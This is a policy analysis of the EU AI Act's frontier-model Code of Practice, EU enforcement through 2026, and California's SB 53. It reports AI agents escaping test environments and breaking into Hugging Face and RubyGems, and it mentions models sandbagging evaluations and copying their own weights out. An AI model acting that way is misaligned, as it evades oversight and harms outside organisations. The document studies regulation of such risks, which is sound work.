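The company must also search for other systemic risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". It might conclude that its model poses none of these, but it must analyse the four specified risks before concluding the same about them.

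### Deciding whether a model is safe enough

Commitment 3 covers the analysis, in which the company gathers background evidence, tests the model, works out how harm might occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Allowing words reflects the state of the science but makes companies' results hard to compare.

The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model, because a weak attempt can make it look safer than it is. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, testers get access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The company must run the whole process before release,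 and it also runs lighter tests at set points during development.

Independent outsiders must also carry out evaluations, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different route to harm. The reference model must have been through the full process or reached the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, while a new flagship that outperforms its predecessors would be unlikely to qualify.

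The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk, for example, so the exception could apply often. The company also decides who counts as adequately qualified, although it has to explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator.

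After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

Commitment 4 comes closest to a power to stop a release. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests might have missed. If the risks are not acceptable, it must take the necessary measures, which can include restricting the model, withholding it or recalling it from the market.

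Each company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it writes itself. For each of the four specified risks, the chapter requires measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, but it sets no common level at which a model becomes too dangerous. Two developers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaching the Code on its face. But unlike Biden's reporting rule, the Code requires a signatory to justify its limit to a regulator in advance and exposes it to later questions if it changes that limit.

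### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, the measures that make a model less likely to cause harm. Samwald and colleagues list options instead of requiring a fixed set. A company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, monitor what users ask, train the model to refuse some requests, or give vetted users access first. The measures it chooses must withstand deliberate attacks, including the kind of jailbreak that led the US government to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

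Commitment 6 requires a signatory to protect the model itself from theft. At a minimum, the signatory must plan for a hostile group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and have serious hacking infrastructure but no existing access. It must also plan for insiders, which the chapter defines to include an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The chapter doesn't explicitly mention state attackers such as foreign intelligence services, which have far more than €1 million. It refers only to "other expected threat actors", which leaves a company some room to decide that it doesn't expect a state attacker.

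The measures include encrypting stored weights, limiting who can access them, and running models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). A company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for public download, and it ends when the company itself publishes the model's weights.

### What the AI Office receives

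The AI Office learns about a particular model mainly through the Model Report that Commitment 7 requires. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and when that conclusion would no longer hold. It describes its tests and results and supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine some of the evidence themselves. It also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

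The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. For its most capable models, the company then updates the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with the central justification without delay. The chapter does not require the company to wait for the Office's response before releasing the model, so the Office may only start reading about a model on the day it becomes available to millions of people.

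Commitment 8 requires companies to assign responsibility for risk within their organisation. A company automatically satisfies this measure if an executive is responsible for managing the risk, a board committee or independent body oversees it, and another senior person who does not also run research or products monitors it. The company can also choose a different arrangement. The commitment also calls for a "healthy risk culture", and one listed sign of this is that the company does not retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

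Commitment 9 defines "without undue delay". The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
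| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

"Exceptional circumstances" can excuse a missed deadline. The developer must provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. By the plain wording of the second category, an attack by test agents like the one on Hugging Face would require a report within five days, even though the company had not launched the attack itself, because its model was involved.

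Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep detailed documentation of their models, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release and to give it to the AI Office on request. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the chapter while outsiders see rather little of the evidence.

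### Nine months of drafting

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published a first draft in November 2024 and a second in December, which was open for comment until mid-January. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters admitted they had focused on individual commitments, measures and performance indicators rather than on making the parts fit together. The final safety chapter contains no performance indicators.

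The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, with sixteen commitments on safety and security. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared its safety measures with what leading companies already promised or did. For most measures, they found precedents in documents from at least five companies. That weakens the complaint that the EU invented the requirements, though a passage in a company's policy doesn't prove the company follows it.

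The draft Code drew objections from opposing sides. Google and Meta complained in February 2025 that it went beyond the AI Act, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code. In March, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. They argued that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament had passed. The final text partly meets their objection. Signatories must consider those risks when they search for dangers, but the risks are not among the four that every signatory must assess.

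The drafters finished the code about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes months of negotiations that ended three weeks before the duties took effect. In *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm Freshfields noted "significant streamlining" of the safety chapter. The number of commitments fell from sixteen to ten, but mostly through mergers, so the requirements were cut less than the count suggests. Outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but an appendix still requires it. Protection of staff against retaliation was weakened more, going from a separate commitment in March to an example of good company culture in July.

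### Who signed

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. At the end of the month, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

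In early September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and listed xAI separately. The 21 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta was still absent, as were the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Commission had listed 28 full signatories in April. By September it had added one and no longer listed eight of the original 28, none of them a major developer.

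The number of signatories is a poor measure of safety, because a small firm can sign without ever training a model above 10^25 operations, and the safety chapter then has no practical effect on it. It matters more that almost every leading American developer accepted the chapter in the summer of 2025, when the US government was telling other countries not to regulate AI. These companies had good commercial reasons to sign, since they wanted to sell in Europe and the duties would apply anyway. Meta's refusal to sign the code looks odder since September 2026, when it signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluation.

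The Commission has since published a second code with a similar name. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* concerns this June 2026 code, which is for companies that generate or publish synthetic images, sound, video and text. Signing it is not evidence of a company's position on catastrophic risk.

### Objections from both sides

Meta's legal complaint has some merit. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or board committees, and it does not tell a company to withhold a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But the Act does require providers to "mitigate" systemic risks, and a company could hardly do that while releasing a model it judged too dangerous. The text gives less support for requiring board committees. The Code's defenders can answer that it is voluntary and that companies may propose other methods. When the final version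 appeared, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Code still placed a disproportionate burden on providers.

Those who want stricter rules object that the chapter lets the company choose the acceptable level of risk and release a model before any official has read about it. The chapter is weaker on this point than its length suggests. A regulator could challenge a bad justification afterwards, but that would be too late for an open-weight model.

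In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it called it "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. In response to the concern about burden, the drafters said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. But they warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well short of the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise it, add measures of capability or make it easier to contest. Covering that many models would impose a serious expense on some companies and make the few most important reports harder to find.

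The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the presumption at 10^25, more than a year after that warning. The procedure for contesting a classification helps one company at a time, and each case takes time from the officials who are supposed to read Model Reports.

The drafters conceded other gaps and recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and a dedicated channel for employees to report dangers anonymously. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, within a total staff of 200 for the Act, and told the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by offering higher pay and directly approaching experts at the leading companies. They wrote that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" because the existing staff, though exceptional, had so many urgent deadlines.

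## EU enforcement and the pressure to weaken the rules

In the first year that the AI Act's duties applied to frontier developers, the European Commission could ask a company how it was meeting them but could not require an answer. It gained the power to require answers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Six days before that date, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed another large part of the Act, which applies mostly to other companies.

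### The AI Office's powers and staff

Four articles of the Act set out what the Commission can do to a provider of general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the answers are not good enough.
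- Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage limit exceeds the fixed limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer could face the same maximum fine, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The 7% maximum in some news reports applies to other violations of the Act.

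The AI Office intends to start with informal talks rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. However, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that an official found some smaller providers forthcoming in these dialogues but larger ones hesitant to share information. The ability to make requests that large providers cannot lawfully refuse is therefore a real gain for the Office, even if no fine follows.

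Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). This extension does little for frontier companies, which replace their best models within months. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for example, both came out in 2026 and get no extra time.

Staffing limits enforcement more than the law does. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Commission official said the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, with 38 working on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European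 Commission’s AI Office*). On either count, the unit has less than half of the 100 people that the drafters of the Code of Practice thought it needed.

The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts. Soares points out that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7 described the AI Office as already expanding by that number. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said only about 35 people work on enforcement and urged the Office to focus them on the few providers with the most capable models.

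The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a confidential channel for employees to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The employee channel could be the most useful of the three, because the summer's incidents happened inside companies' own test systems, where few outsiders could have noticed them.

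### From July to November 2026

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before they became public. The officials said they would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally", according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, had complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack was "silence".

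The first formal requests for information went out in late August. Borak (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is too late for at least some of them. The firm may have used the date of Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published over the weekend of 29 August. The Commission repeated the news on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

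About 20 of these companies received questions about copyright and training data, and only about ten, the developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the AI Office's safety questions covered how companies keep people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The office left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

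The Office sent the requests with guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. It was sensible to press companies on this, since the Code of Practice leaves them a good deal of discretion over such evaluations.

The Commission named no recipients until 9 October, when Virkkunen told European news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. In the same interview, reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said that the industry's warnings about its own technology could be part of its marketing. But she added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

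She also convened the scientific panel that day. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who also helped draft the Code. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen listed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators. The outlet also reported that the Commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, but Virkkunen's later description of the procedure does not support calling it an investigation.

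On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen revealed this in Lisbon to four journalists, including one from ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She said the Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests and now wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission a full picture, partly because the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

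One such case was already public. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. When the Lisbon journalists asked Virkkunen whether the two companies had met their duty to report, she said yes. She can only have meant that they had reported some of their incidents.

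She told the journalists that requests for information always come first, though the Commission could also open investigations. So more than three months after the powers began, the Commission had not formally investigated or fined any frontier developer.

Whether this is slow depends on what one expects of the period. Touzet thought that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years", and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued in May that the Office's early choices would determine whether providers took the Code seriously or treated it as a "voluntary gesture". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called information requests necessary but "not enough". But a hasty decision based on incomplete facts would be easy to overturn in court, and an Office with some 35 enforcement staff cannot run many cases at once. The content of the November questions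 is more worrying than their timing, because developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a regulator that receives those reports should not have to ask how many incidents there were.

### Models still under test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and not all of the models behind them were on sale. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). It is therefore uncertain whether the AI Act applied to this incident, the most serious yet of the kind the Act was meant to prevent.

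Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as "product legislation", centred on when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. The Act as adopted in 2024 also excludes research, testing and development before that point. In a February 2025 interview for Ta Nea's *Χένα Βιρκούνεν* (2025), Virkkunen said that the EU's laws do not apply at the research stage, though she was talking about high-risk products rather than frontier models.

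The Commission has given two answers that do not quite match. In September 2026 it told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until retirement. A Commission official later told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico, which quotes this statement, notes that such a broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies concerned.

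If the duties run from the start of training, OpenAI had to consider before the attack whether its agents could escape, and the Commission can examine whether its precautions were adequate. If the duties begin with the escape, OpenAI could have broken the rules only by what it did afterwards, such as reporting late.

The Act gives good support to the first reading for models that a developer plans to release in Europe. The deadline for notifying the Commission about a model can fall before training ends, and legislators would hardly have written such a rule if they had no interest in unreleased models. The rule is weaker evidence for models that the developer never plans to release. Andrš argues that even these models may fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. She considers this especially important because developers increasingly use internal models to build the next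 ones.

The official's narrower reading has some support, because the testing exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An accidental escape does not fit that phrase well, though, since nobody had decided to test anything on Hugging Face.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its most drastic remedies may not achieve much. It cannot withdraw or recall a model that is not on the market, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also claim to have shut the model down and moved to a different one. He would rather have regulators check whether companies keep their promises under the Code, and specify what they may require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That approach has a decent chance of working with OpenAI and Anthropic. By signing the Code, both committed to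 testing models during development and reporting serious incidents, so they would find it hard to argue that their responsibility begins at release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. The Commission also denies any gap in the law. When Amodei called for slower development in September, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That week, however, von der Leyen promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace.

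### Pressure from companies and Washington

Efforts to loosen the AI Act began long before these incidents. In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Virkkunen told Ta Nea that the directive would have overlapped with the AI Act and denied that the EU was giving in to American demands. But she also told a Finnish newspaper that she agreed with Vance's complaint that European rules were too burdensome, according to MTV Uutiset's *Virkkunen*. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, feared that the EU was cutting its rules to appease American technology companies.

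In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, also asked the Commission to halt parts of the Act for two years. These parts included the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to begin within weeks. The Commission refused, the duties began on schedule, and Mistral signed the Code.

American pressure came mostly as threats over other laws. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for large platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Around the same time, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to von der Leyen urging her to use the new AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Enforcement still began on 2 August. Trump's threat could have made the Commission more reluctant since then to fine an American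 developer, but the small staff and the usual order of procedure would also explain that reluctance.

The EU also wants access to these developers' best models. When the US export order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). A regulator worried about losing that access has a reason to treat a company leniently, even without a threat from the US government.

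Developers no longer simply ask for fewer rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September 2026 for industry-led safety standards, developed alongside government oversight. The companies said this could prevent a "race to the bottom". It would also give them more influence over what counts as adequate. The Commission also faced pressure from the opposite side when members of the European Parliament warned in May that the rules were inadequate for models such as Mythos, Agence Europe reported.

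### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in late 2025, promising a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly" application of the AI Act. It mainly delayed the rules on high-risk AI, which cover *uses* of AI that can seriously affect people's lives, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay gives European standards bodies time to write the technical standards that companies need. The Omnibus did not change the main rules on frontier models.

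| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children | None | From 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
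| Commission's power to fine those providers | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Presumption of systemic risk | Above 10^25 operations | Unchanged |
| Commission's option to give a code of practice general validity | Available | Removed |

The change in the last row helps companies such as Meta that declined to sign the Code. However, the Omnibus centralised some enforcement in Brussels. The AI Office now has sole charge of enforcement for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most developers' chatbots. For those systems, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, according to the law firm's summary on Mondaq.

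### Safety and competitiveness

There is a good case that Europe, too, has moved from safety to competitiveness. In about eighteen months the EU abandoned its liability directive, promised €200 billion of investment in AI and delayed the rules that would have protected the most people from everyday harm. Even enforcement now has an economic purpose. The Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7 presents the enlarged AI Office as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with efforts to catch up with the US and China. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important thing was to develop European models faster so that Europe would not depend on American or Chinese ones.

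Defenders of the EU's record can answer that this evidence concerns the wrong part of the law, since delaying the rules on hiring software does not change the duties to test frontier models for biological risk or loss of control. The EU refused to suspend those duties in 2025, began enforcing them on time in 2026 despite Trump's threats, and has put binding questions to both American and Chinese developers. Virkkunen also predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would soon return to the idea, because without guardrails they risked very serious incidents.

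The reply is right about frontier models, and it shows that competitiveness has not displaced safety in this part of European law, but it is weaker evidence about motives. The high-risk rules would have applied to many European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the duties on the most capable models apply to perhaps 5 to 15 providers, most of them American or Chinese. A government that cared only about helping its own industry might also have delayed the high-risk rules and kept the duties on the most capable models. The EU's 2027 budget should be a better guide to its priorities, since the 38 proposed posts would roughly double the enforcement staff that Touzet counted.

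## What California's SB 53 requires and how it passed

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the AI Office questioned again in November 2026, are based in San Francisco and must also comply with a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement that developers write a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It dropped most of the provisions that would have let others check a developer's work or overrule its decisions.

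### SB 1047 and the veto

Both houses had passed the earlier bill by 29 August 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required a developer to have a written safety protocol before training began. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and switching off every copy of the model under its control.

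The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the rules.

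SB 1047 would also have made developers liable for what their models did. The attorney general could have sued if a model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), which compares the two bills. For a model trained with $1 billion worth of computing, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $100 million. Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

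In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by how people use them. He wrote that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial. He wanted rules grounded in evidence and pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was then developing. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

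Newsom's objection to regulating models by size has some merit, since training compute is a rough proxy for danger. But it is unlikely to have decided the matter, because the bill he signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The second bill differed mainly in how much it required of developers. His reliance on the federal institute also looks weaker now, because its priorities changed under Trump.

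### The expert report

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state find another approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

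The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers require developers to publish how they handle risk, because developers know the most about their models but disclose little. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on the effects of models once in use. The report compares this limited disclosure with how the tobacco industry hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

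Bommasani and colleagues warn that transparency is "often insufficient" without a way to check what companies disclose. For verification, they recommend independent outside evaluations, legal protection for the researchers who conduct them, whistleblower protections, and an incident reporting system.

### What changed between the two bills

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations |
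| Safety plan | Developer must write, publish and follow it | Large developers must write, publish and follow it |
| Unacceptably risky models | Ban on release | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
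| Liability for harm a model causes | Yes | No |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for certain employees |

SB 53 also kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but work on it can begin only once the legislature funds it.

Amendments in early September 2025 narrowed SB 53 to meet industry's objections, after the Senate had passed it 37–0 and an Assembly committee had approved it 10–0. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also replaced a requirement that developers publish their assessments of risk from models they use internally with a requirement to send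 the state confidential summaries.

Legislators also deleted a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, includes the deleted clause. The auditor would have judged whether a company had substantially followed its own safety protocol and sent the attorney general a summary. Of all the late cuts, this one departs furthest from the expert report, because the state must rely mostly on developers and their employees to find out whether a published account is true.

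### Which developers and which risks

The 10^26-operation threshold covers a model's original training plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and later modified with another 3 × 10^25 therefore crosses the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26.

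Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore raise billions from investors, train a model as capable as any on the market and still have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

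Most of the law concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of the model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
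- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up slowly. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal a total of $2 billion, the total would exceed the threshold but no single incident would.

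This is narrower than the EU's Code of Practice, which makes signatories assess large-scale manipulation as well and sets no minimum number of victims.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

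The state does not set the content of these policies. For example, a company must describe its approach to using third-party evaluators, but it could probably comply by saying that it uses none. The law also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because they face a penalty for breaking their own framework and a vague one is harder to break.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company can put this information in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

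Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see an unredacted protocol on request, but SB 53 does not include that right.

A large developer must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Because the law explicitly covers internal use, California avoids part of the argument that the EU is having over unreleased models.

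SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

### When a break-in is a "critical safety incident"

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

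The definition is easier to understand with an example. Suppose that a company tests how well its new frontier model can hack. The model gets out of the test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files, and nobody is hurt. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.** The break-in does not qualify because nobody was injured. It would not qualify even if the stolen files were the weights of a rival's best model.
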